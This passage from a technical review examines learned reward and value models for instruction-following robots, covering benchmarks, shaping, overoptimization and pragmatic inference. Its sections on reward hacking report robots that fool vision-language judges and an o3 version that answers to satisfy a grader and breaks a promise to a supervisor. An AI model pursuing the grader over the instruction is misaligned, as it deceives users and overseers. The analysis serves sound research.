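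SARM, an earlier model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same targets, had an average error of 3.5 points on the bottles. Its rank correlation of 0.978 was higher than REMORA's, but its estimates were much less smooth. On the parcels, REMORA was better on every measure, with an average error of 1.1 points compared with 1.8 for SARM.

The parcel results contain almost no information about errors, because only one of the 196 test recordings includes one. For the bottles, 25 of the 120 test recordings do. Even there, errors make up only about 3% of the annotated frames in the whole collection, and the benchmark averages over all frames, so a model could misjudge most errors and still score well. Reporting accuracy during and just after errors would be more informative. Every recording also ends in success, so the benchmark does not test whether a model recognises that a robot will never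 recover.

ReSTEP can show that a model responds to events rather than elapsed time, but not that it responds to the instruction's wording, because Wang and colleagues trained a separate version for each task and always gave it that task's instruction.

### When do two instructions differ in meaning?

A matching test assumes that the experimenters know which instructions are different. In *DAIL*, Xie and colleagues define this difference using the Q-function. They take a policy π that is within ε of optimal in every state, and compare the values of its actions under the two instructions. The instructions l₁ and l₂ differ in meaning if

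E_π |Q_π(s, a, l₁) − Q_π(s, a, l₂)| ≥ δ,

and have the same meaning if this average gap is at most δ/2. Between δ/2 and δ, the definition gives no verdict.

In the corridor, "go to the red door" and "walk to the red door" reward the same event, so the gap is 0. The gap is large between the red-door and blue-door instructions. For an agent that always steps right, the step right from cell 2 has a value of 0.81 under the red-door instruction and 0 under the blue-door instruction.

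This example also shows a problem with the definition, which calls for a shared policy that is close to optimal, because no policy is close to optimal for both doors. The definition gives a sensible answer for such opposite instructions only if π needs to be close to optimal for just one of them. The fixed threshold δ is also a problem. If both doors were 50 steps away, no value would exceed 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, and the gap would probably fall below δ even though the doors are in opposite directions. The definition also covers only what an instruction asks for in one environment, which is narrower than what its words mean. "Go to the red door" and "go to the door on the right" ask for the same thing in this corridor, but not in one where the doors have changed places.

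### Instructions as arbitrary numbers

Xie and colleagues argue that agents confuse tasks when there are many instructions. Their main illustration is the grid experiment described earlier, which used arbitrary numbers to refer to ten goals. Success fell sharply as the count of these numbers grew from 1 to 512.

The 1,024 recorded walks give each number an average of 64 walks when there are 16 numbers, but only two when there are 512. If neither of those two walks reaches the goal, no learning method could work out which of the ten goals the number refers to. With 512 numbers, about 51 refer to each goal, but the network has no information linking these synonyms. The experiment shows how quickly learning fails when instructions have no structure to exploit. Agents might not fail as quickly with 512 English sentences, which do have such structure.

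Xie and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much data is enough to tell tasks apart. For M tasks with different meanings, a method that estimates average returns succeeds with probability at least 1 − η if the number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ C log(3M²/η)/δ²,

where C is a constant that depends on the returns. Halving the gap δ multiplies the required data by four. The number of tasks matters much less. With η = 0.05, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 only about doubles the requirement. The theorem doesn't explain the drop in the grid experiment, because M counts tasks with different meanings, and there were never more than ten of those.

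The theorem gives a second bound for methods that learn the whole distribution of returns, not just the average. It has the same form, but with a different constant and with δ replaced by d, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if one instruction always yields a return of 0.5 and another yields 0 or 1 with equal chance, their averages are identical, so no amount of data on averages can distinguish them, but the distance between their distributions is 0.5. The distance d is never smaller than the gap between the averages.

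The two bounds do not by themselves establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that learning distributions takes less data when there are many tasks. The number of tasks, M, enters both bounds in the same way, so their ratio does not change with M, and that ratio depends on the unknown constants. Each bound also gives a sufficient amount of data, which may be more than a method needs.

### Does DAIL help with real sentences?

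DAIL learns a distribution of returns for each state, action and instruction. It also has a contrastive loss that pulls the embedding of a recording towards that of its own instruction and away from those of other instructions, much like a test of matching recordings to instructions. DAIL chooses actions using the average of the predicted returns, so the distributions can help only by improving what the network learns.

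Xie and colleagues tested it on BabyAI, the grid world with instructions such as "put the yellow key next to a green ball". The table gives success rates in percent on tasks outside the training distribution, averaged over three training runs. Conservative Q-learning is the algorithm used in the experiment with numbers.

| Type of instruction | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
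| Open | 94.4 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Go to | 90.3 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| Pick up | 78.4 | 71.9 | 87.6 |
| Put next to | 27.4 | 27.6 | 49.1 |
| All | 74.1 | 72.6 | 81.7 |

DAIL helps little with the easy instructions but a lot with "put next to", which requires the agent to identify two objects and tell their roles apart. A better grasp of the instruction should help there, but these tasks also take more steps, so success rates alone cannot show whether the agent responds better to the words or plans better. Ordinary Q-learning did slightly worse overall than imitation, so learning a value function was not enough to make the agent attend to its instructions.

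### Rewording an instruction

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, changed only the words. They used a pretrained vision-language model to detect from video whether a simulated robot had succeeded, and gave it the official description of each task. The model often signalled success too early, for instance when the robot had picked up an object but not yet put it in the right place, and it sometimes missed real successes. An agent trained on the false positives collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

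Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for a better wording before the agent starts to learn. It needs between 3 and 20 demonstrations, with human labels for when the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration off at every possible moment, so a demonstration of 100 frames yields 100 clips, most of them unfinished. A second vision-language model receives the current wording, a demonstration and some examples of wrong judgements, and proposes a new wording. The method keeps the proposal if it improves the score

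(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted),

and repeats this 100 times. The parameters of both models stay the same.

Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. A perfect wording scores 1.01. A wording that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, while one that makes it accept every real success but also 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches a wording that makes the model reject everything, so they run it several times from different starting points, with different models proposing the changes, and keep the best result.

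The new wordings reduced false positives, and agents trained on the resulting rewards did better across a range of simulated tasks than agents trained on rewards from other pretrained models. The method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

The same model can judge the same video differently when the instruction is reworded, even though the task has not changed. The model may be responding to a difference in meaning. For example, "Pick up the can and place it in the bin" leaves it somewhat unclear when the task is over, while a longer instruction can state that the can must be in the bin and out of the gripper. But the model may also be responding to features of the phrasing that make no difference to a person. Demo2Reward cannot distinguish these two explanations, because it accepts any wording that improves the score.

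Xie and colleagues' definition has conditions for both sameness and difference, which suggests how to separate sensitivity to meaning from sensitivity to wording. A value function that follows meaning should change when "open" becomes "close", and stay nearly constant when "shut" replaces "close". The matching tests by Chen, Liang and Huang and their colleagues measure only whether the value changes when the meaning does. A scorer could pass all of them and still give different values to two paraphrases. LOReL's lower success rate with rephrased instructions suggests that this happens in practice.

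Demo2Reward's clips also confound task completion with elapsed time. Every unfinished clip is the beginning of a successful demonstration, so the finished clips always come later within each demonstration. A wording that led the model to accept only long videos could score well if the demonstrations were of similar length. None of the clips shows a robot that has failed for good or is doing a different task. The improvement in the agents' behaviour is more convincing than the improvement on the clips, because an agent in training produces many failures that the search never included.

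## What happens when an agent acts to raise the learned value?

Agents that Gumbsch and colleagues trained on false positives collected more and more reward without completing their tasks. This can happen even when false positives are rare in the recordings used to test a score, because the test measures average error over the recorded behaviour. An agent that acts on the score favours whatever scores highest, whether because the situation is good or because the score is wrong.

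### Choosing among more proposals

Suppose a robot uses best-of-N steering, and its policy proposes three kinds of movement.

| Movement | Share of proposals | Score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor | 79% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Misjudged | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The score is exactly right for 99% of proposed movements, and its average error overall is 0.01. A misjudged movement might put the gripper in front of the camera, so that an object still on the table appears to be in the robot's grasp.

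The robot samples N proposed movements and executes the one with the highest score. If the sample contains any misjudged movements, the robot picks one of them. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. A misjudged movement's score is too high by 1, so the expected error in the chosen movement's score is also 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

| N | Expected score of the chosen movement | True chance of success | Expected error |
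|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

More proposals help at first, because the sample is more likely to contain a good movement. The true chance of success peaks at about 0.68 with twelve proposals and then falls, while the score keeps rising.

The chosen movement's score tends to be too high even when the scoring errors average zero. If eight proposed movements are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is about 0.14 too high on average. This does no harm when all eight would have done equally well, but it can when some of the overrated movements are bad.

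Singh and colleagues, whose robots choose among eight proposals, checked for overestimation while pretraining SeeQ by comparing the Q-values of recorded actions with the returns that followed. After an initial period of underestimation, the average difference stayed close to zero. But this average covers recorded actions, and the robot executes the proposals with the highest scores. In the example above, the same check on ordinary proposals would give an error of 0.01 whether the robot chose among 8 proposals or 256.

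Steering at least doesn't change the policy, so misjudged movements remain 1% of its proposals. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to make high-scoring movements more frequent. After enough training on this score, the policy might propose little else.

### Potential-based shaping

There is one way to give an agent a learned score as extra reward without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed this in 1999. Let Φ(s) be any function of the state, called a potential. At each step the agent receives its usual reward plus

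γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the shaping term from Fu and colleagues' simulated houses and from the RynnValue experiments. Over an episode of T steps, its discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)].

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. This is called telescoping, and it leaves only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is 0 in every state where an episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The same holds for an endless episode if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, because γᵀ then shrinks to zero. The total extra reward therefore depends only on where the agent started. For every policy,

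Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so it changes neither the ranking of the actions nor the optimal policy. The same is true of a potential that depends on the instruction, Φ(s, l), as long as the instruction stays fixed during the episode.

The corridor shows how this limits the damage from a bad score. Suppose the task is to reach the red door and Φ is the learned value, which is right for cell 2 (0.81) but gives cell 1 a value of 0.95 instead of 0.729. An agent in cell 2 that steps left gains 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.81 = 0.045. Stepping back gives it 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.95 = −0.221. The discounted total for the detour is −0.154, the same as with the correct value for cell 1. The error makes the wrong step look attractive at first and may slow learning, but the agent cannot increase its total by going back and forth.

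This guarantee requires another reward that already defines the task. Huang and colleagues, for instance, added RynnValue's shaping term to human judgements of success. If the shaping term were the only reward, every policy would earn the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the agent would have nothing to learn. Also, if an attempt stops at a time limit and Φ is not set to 0 there, the agent keeps γᵀΦ(s_T) and can gain by finishing in a state where Φ is too high.

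### The score as the reward

Researchers who have no other reward often use the learned score itself as the reward. The guarantee does not cover this, and even a perfectly accurate score can then produce the wrong behaviour.

Suppose the agent in the corridor receives the correct value of each cell it enters, and the episode ends at the red door. From cell 3, stepping to the door earns 1. Pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever earns 0.81 and 0.9 alternately, for a discounted total of (0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.9²) = 8.5, so the best policy is to stay close to the door and never reach it.

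Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting 1 from Robometer's progress score, which makes the reward negative at every step before completion. Letting the episode continue after success also works, because the agent then receives the highest reward at every step it spends in the finished state. Both remedies depend on the score correctly distinguishing finished states from unfinished ones. If a state in which the robot only hovers over the object also scores 1, the agent can stay there without penalty.

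Giving the robot a single score at the end of each attempt prevents pacing, since the robot can collect that score only once. The score must still accurately reflect how the attempt ended.

### Turning successes into failures

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to give such a final score, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for a final state that meets every requirement.

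Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment and show successful demonstrations, which they labelled 5. To create examples with lower scores, they kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video counts as no success for an instruction to clean the pot, and as partial progress for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move the right object. They call this counterfactual relabelling, the reverse of hindsight relabelling, which finds an instruction that a failed attempt does fulfil.

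The process has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene and what the robot does.
2. It plans an instruction for each score from 1 to 4, so that each is closer to being fulfilled than the one before.
3. A smaller language model writes the instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the results and rejects those that do not fit the video or the scoring rules.

Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instruction. They added RoboArena, a collection of attempts by robot policies that includes real failures and human scores. The training set has 45,072 examples.

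The benchmark contains another 2,831 examples with tasks that do not appear in training. A person checked each example. Lee and colleagues ranked 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the label. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
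| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Memmel and colleagues have since reported better results with GPT-6 Astra than those of the trained models. Even at the time, the ranking may have been somewhat unreliable, because GPT-5 mini helped to plan and filter the labels, and the people who checked them saw its reasoning. This may be why GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5. On RoboArena, where people scored the attempts independently, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen model.

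The generated failures also had an uneven effect. When Lee and colleagues left them out, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark but fell slightly on RoboArena, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are not varied enough for a general model. That may be true, but the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations with labels made by the same process that generated the failures. The comparison therefore shows that generated failures help a model score other generated failures, but not how much they help with real failures on other robots.

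### Do better scores train better robots?

Lee and colleagues first tested this in simulation. They trained robots on three tasks using versions of a reward model that differed in accuracy. The more accurate versions produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83.

They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. They changed only the source of the reward and ran 20 trials for each result.

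| Source of the reward | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the benchmark, although two tasks and two models are little evidence for a general rule. On either task, the difference between the results from RoboReward's rewards and a person's could be due to chance. The gap between Gemini and a person on the monkey task is too large for that, since Gemini's rewards led to 2 successes and the person's led to 15.

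Mean absolute error is an incomplete guide to this kind of training because it weights overestimates and underestimates equally and barely reflects rare, large mistakes. Giving one video in 50 a 5 instead of a 1 adds only 0.08 to the average error, but reinforcement learning would make such videos more common.

Lee and colleagues found such mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. In one attempt to open the drawer, the gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 to another attempt in which the robot opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a video that ended with the monkey in the air above the towel. When prompted to describe the failed drawer attempt, the model named the right objects but invented the decisive events, saying that the fingers closed around the handle and the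 arm dragged the box. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

### A judge with no other reward to correct it

In these experiments the robot started with a policy that sometimes succeeded. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations or success signal. Their only reward was a model's judgement of the video.

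Their own judge, SOLE-R1, is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. At each time step, it takes as input the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous estimate. It generates a short description of what has changed, then a progress score from −100 to 100. Schroeder and colleagues tried potential-based shaping but found that the score itself, scaled and limited to a fixed range, was sufficient as the reward.

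SOLE-R1 was tested on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Models trained to score robot videos, including Robometer and RoboReward, led to almost no success outside one of the simulators. Those models had improved existing policies in their developers' experiments, but a robot that starts from random movements produces videos quite unlike their training videos.

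To find out why robots failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success, the highest progress score the judge gave, with true success as measured by the environment. Two patterns emerged:

- **Reward hacking:** perceived success is high and true success is low. The robot has found behaviour that the judge overrates.
- **Too little signal:** both are low. The judge recognises that the task is not done, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

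Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward hacking. Robots learned to place objects, or their own arms, so that the image suggested success. For example, a gripper that blocked the view of an object could appear to have lifted it. Most failures with SOLE-R1 were not reward hacking. In a review of 100 attempts across all the judges, falsely detecting success was the main error in 9% of SOLE-R1's failures, 42% of GPT-5's and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a button being pressed. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were split among several judges.

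Schroeder and colleagues also removed parts of SOLE-R1's training. Without the written accounts, its scores became flatter and more often gave robots too little signal. Reward hacking increased substantially when they removed the realistic failures, which came from simulated demonstrations with random movements inserted. That second version still learned from partly reversed videos, as Robometer does. Reversed videos teach a model that progress can fall, but they contain only states from successful attempts. A robot in training reaches many other states, such as having its gripper in the right place with nothing in it.

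SOLE-R1 is therefore harder to exploit, but it helps a robot learn somewhat less. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit its errors in unfamiliar conditions, and that a physical robot needs separate safety limits.

### A stricter threshold

A less demanding remedy is to count an attempt as successful only when the judge is confident. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with a small vision-language model as the judge. They used a world model, which predicts future images from actions, to generate videos of what a robot's policy might do. The policy then learned to imitate the videos that the judge labeled successful.

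Guo and colleagues found that the judge accepted too many failures when prompted for a plain yes or no. Of 40 attempts they labelled by hand, the judge accepted 23, and 8 of those were failures, so about a third of the examples for imitation would have been wrong. They then accepted a video only if the judge's probability of answering "yes" was above 0.8, and they report that false positives dropped significantly.

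A stricter threshold usually also rejects more real successes. Guo and colleagues could accept this because the world model produced 500 attempts per task and they needed only the good ones. After two rounds, the average success rate over five tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for imitating only successful real attempts. They did not train a robot without the threshold, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from it.

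The world model needed a correction too. When Guo and colleagues trained it further on expert demonstrations alone, it predicted success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. Training it on the robot's own attempts as well reduced that number to 1. When a world model generates the videos, even a perfect judge can accept a success that would never have happened.

A threshold removes low-confidence false positives, but it doesn't remove the misjudged movement in the best-of-N example, which has a score of 1. If a robot practised for long enough against a threshold of 0.8, it would learn to repeat the mistakes that still passed. Two rounds of imitation apply much less optimization pressure.

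### Good for the subtask, bad for the task

An agent can also do damage by raising an accurate value. SeeQ's values cover only the current subtask. Singh and colleagues warn that a robot packing groceries may knock over another item while packing the current one. Knocking over the item doesn't affect the current subtask, but it makes later ones harder.

Suppose the robot can make a fast movement or a careful one. The fast movement packs the current item with probability 0.95 but knocks over the next, which the robot then packs with probability 0.5. The careful movement packs each item with probability 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the subtask values are 0.95 and 0.9, so the robot chooses the fast movement. It then packs both items with probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, compared with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the careful movement.

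More data on the current subtask would not help, because both values are already correct. A value for the whole task would reflect the fallen item but is harder to learn. Singh and colleagues suggest combining subtask values with an estimate of later consequences, but they have not yet tried this.

### Does the agent pursue the instruction or the score?

The policies of the robots that fooled GPT-5 were ordinary networks that started from random movements, and training reinforced whatever earned reward. They did not need any concept of a judge. A large language model can also represent the process that scores it and adjust its behaviour to suit that process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

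One example comes from a version of OpenAI's o3 model late in its training. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Such conflicts are normally hidden, because a model that follows the instruction behaves the same as one that pursues the score as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Stating a conflict in the prompt is an unreliable test, since a capable model may treat the statement as false or detect the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that stated a claim about the grader as fact.

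One claim is not enough. If a model learns that graders reward a certain style of code and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

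gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f).

A model that always chooses the style the grader rewards has a gap of 1, one that always chooses the style users reward has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both parties has a gap of 0. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each party rewarded but not how AI models behave, so the model could not copy an example.

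To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly indicated whom each model had learned to please. They also measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed much less in a second model with weaker training in cheating.

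They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed relatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not complete its task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

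| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have broken more promises in the right-hand column, where the leadership wanted the task done, but the late version broke fewer. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it had learned from any documents, so the documents about honest grading accounted for most of the difference between the two columns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that all the documents also made honesty more prominent, which would lower both rates.

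These results come from one training run and mostly coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues caution that differences between the document sets could have favoured one party. Their measure also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose. No comparable experiment exists for the robots described above. But any reward-seeking agent would treat an instruction mainly as evidence of what the grader will reward.

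### More varied training

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to examine when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking over behaviour that earns high reward without any thought of reward. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough.

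Suppose each of 1,000 training updates multiplies the weight of any strategy that earned reward by 1.01. In a single environment, a trick that works only there grows as fast as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each local trick benefits from only 100 of them and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy grows about 21,000-fold and can overtake tricks that were thousands of times as common at the start.

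This remains a hypothesis. Højmark and colleagues did not test it, because they followed one run over time and did not compare varied training with narrow training. Following the instruction is also a general strategy, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. The advantage comes when the grader is wrong, as with the closed drawer that scored 5 out of 5, because an agent that pursues the score then gets a higher score than one that follows the instruction.

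## How much of what a person wants does an instruction carry?

People leave most of what they want unsaid, so an agent meant to serve a speaker has to use the instruction to predict what the speaker wants, much as a reward-seeking agent uses it to predict what its grader will reward. Someone who says "go to the red door" probably also wants the agent to avoid breaking a vase on the way. If the instruction's reward is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, a route that breaks the vase has the same value as an equally short route around it.

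### An instruction as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how an agent can combine an instruction with what it knew before. For a possible reward function r, an instruction l and a context c,

P(r | l, c) ∝ P(l | r, c) P(r).

The prior, P(r), is how likely people are to have these wants in the first place. The likelihood, P(l | r, c), is how likely a person with these wants is to choose these words in this context.

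Suppose 95% of people would mind a broken vase, and people who would mind are as likely to say "go to the red door" as people who would not. After the instruction, the probability that the speaker would mind is still 95%. The sentence carries information only about the door, so everything the agent knows about the vase comes from the prior. Most of the systems in earlier sections assign each sentence a single reward, which amounts to giving one reading a probability of 1.

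### Literal and pragmatic listeners

The likelihood requires a model of how people choose their words. Rational speech act theory, which comes from cognitive science, provides one. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, describe its three parts, which in this report's notation are

L₀(r | l) ∝ 1 if l is literally true of r, and 0 otherwise

S₁(l | r) ∝ exp(β U(l, r)), usually with U(l, r) = log L₀(r | l)

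L₁(r | l) ∝ S₁(l | r) P(r).

The literal listener, L₀, rules out only what contradicts the dictionary meaning of the words. The speaker, S₁, tends to choose the sentence that would best inform L₀, and does so more reliably as β increases. The pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice.

A speaker who could say "put away some of the cups" or "put away all of the cups" says "some". The speaker wants either all the cups put away or some put away and some left out, with equal prior probability.

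1. For the literal listener, "some" is true in both cases, because putting away all the cups includes putting away some. Each case has probability 1/2. "All" fits only one case, which gets probability 1.
2. With β = 1, a speaker who wants all the cups put away gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, and so says "some" a third of the time. A speaker who wants a few left out always says "some".
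3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares 1 with 1/3 and concludes that the speaker wants a few cups left out with probability 3/4.

With β = 3, the weight of 1/2 becomes 1/8 and the listener's confidence rises to 0.9. A reward function built on the literal meaning would give a robot full reward for putting away every cup, but for the pragmatic listener that outcome has an expected reward of only 0.1.

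The inference depends on an accurate model of the speaker. If a person says "some" without having thought about whether to leave any out, the word is not evidence that they want an exception, and the pragmatic listener would be wrongly confident that they do.

### One flight or a lasting preference?

"I'd like the JetBlue flight" can express a choice among today's flights or a lasting preference for the airline. The difference matters to an agent that will later book other flights without instructions. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model a speaker who does some of both:

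S₁(l | r, c) = α P_action(l | r, c) + (1 − α) P_reward(l | r)

P_action is the probability of the sentence if the speaker only wants to get the right flight this time. P_reward is its probability if the speaker is describing a general preference. The weight α represents how much the speaker cares about the present choice alone.

Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive on offer, and the traveller is equally likely to favour JetBlue or expensive flights. Either kind of traveller would choose this flight and could call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight", so P_action is 0.5 in both cases. When describing a general preference, a traveller who favours JetBlue might mention the airline 90% of the time, and one who favours expensive flights 10% of the time. If the traveller says "the JetBlue flight" and α = 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.7 and 0.3, so the listener is 70%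 confident that the traveller favours JetBlue. That confidence would be 50% with α = 1 and 90% with α = 0.

Lin and colleagues tested their model on a game for two people, a user and an assistant. The user received a randomly generated set of preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each of six rounds, both players saw three flights. The user described the best one in the first round, and in later rounds the assistant could guess or ask for another description. Both players lost points for wrong guesses, and correct guesses without help earned extra, so users had a reason to give descriptions that would still help in later rounds. Paid volunteers played 813 games and wrote 2,568 messages, from "i like the flight that is $64" to "anything but american".

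The model read the messages and estimated the user's preferences. Lin and colleagues then used these estimates to pick a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, and counted how often the pick was the best one. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model learned from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The flight that the message referred to | 52.8% |
| The message as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
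| Both, with α = 0.5 | 59.1% |

The top row represents earlier methods, such as Fu and colleagues', which learn the reward only from the behaviour that a command refers to. Those methods lose much of what the words convey. Using the chosen flight as well as the words improved accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, though the flights became more useful as a game went on. People kept mentioning their strongest preferences, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features.

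Even the combined model did slightly worse than one that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the others (60.2%). Some of the shortfall comes from the fixed α. Choosing the better of the two single-source models for each round in hindsight would have given 62.9%. Lin and colleagues leave open how to tell which kind of message a user has sent. In their example, "i like the cheap jetblue flight", the word "jetblue" may express a preference or just identify the flight.

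Two features of the test affect how far the figures apply elsewhere. The evaluation used the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. Because the preferences were random, the model could not use ordinary knowledge, such as most people's preference for cheaper flights. With real travellers, that knowledge could make the task easier.

### Instructions, descriptions and autonomy

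Lin and colleagues fixed α, but how far ahead a speaker should look depends on what the agent will do next. Sumers and colleagues studied this with a guide who advises mushroom pickers. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, each feature adds to or subtracts from its worth, and each patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". If the patch doesn't contain the mushroom named in the instruction, the picker chooses at random.

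If the picker will visit H patches and the guide can see only the first, the average usefulness of the advice is

U(l) = (1/H) U_present(l) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(l).

The horizon H measures the picker's autonomy. With H = 1 the guide supervises every choice, and with a large H the picker mostly acts alone. Suppose an instruction is worth 2 in the first patch and an average of 0.3 in each later one, while a description is worth 1.5 in the first and an average of 0.8 in each later one. The instruction is better for one patch, the two tie for two patches, and the description is better for four, averaging 0.975 per patch against 0.725.

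In simulations, instructions worked best at a horizon of one (H = 1), and descriptions overtook them as the horizon grew. Instructions remained useful at longer horizons when a patch held more mushrooms, because a description gives one fact about one feature, which seldom identifies the best of many options.

People behaved in much the same way. In an experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists who were visiting one, two or four patches. They mostly gave instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more. Sumers and colleagues then gave the 2,772 pieces of advice to simulated listeners. The table shows the average reward in later patches. It also shows the regret, the total reward lost relative to perfect choices, when each listener went on to learn by trial and error.

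| Listener | Reward in later patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the advice | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Pragmatic inference helped only with instructions, where it added 0.42 to the average reward. A literal listener learns nothing from "take the spotted green one" about patches without that mushroom, while a pragmatic listener infers that spots or green are probably good. On descriptions, pragmatic inference lowered the reward by 0.07. In the speaker model, people give whatever advice leads to the best behaviour, even if it exaggerates, so the listener treated "spotted is worth +1" as possibly meaning +2, when in fact the participants almost always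 told the truth.

### Assuming too long a horizon

A listener can also read too much into an instruction. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated speakers who cared only about the visible patch and listeners who believed the speakers were teaching them for later patches. These listeners did worse in later patches than the literal listener.

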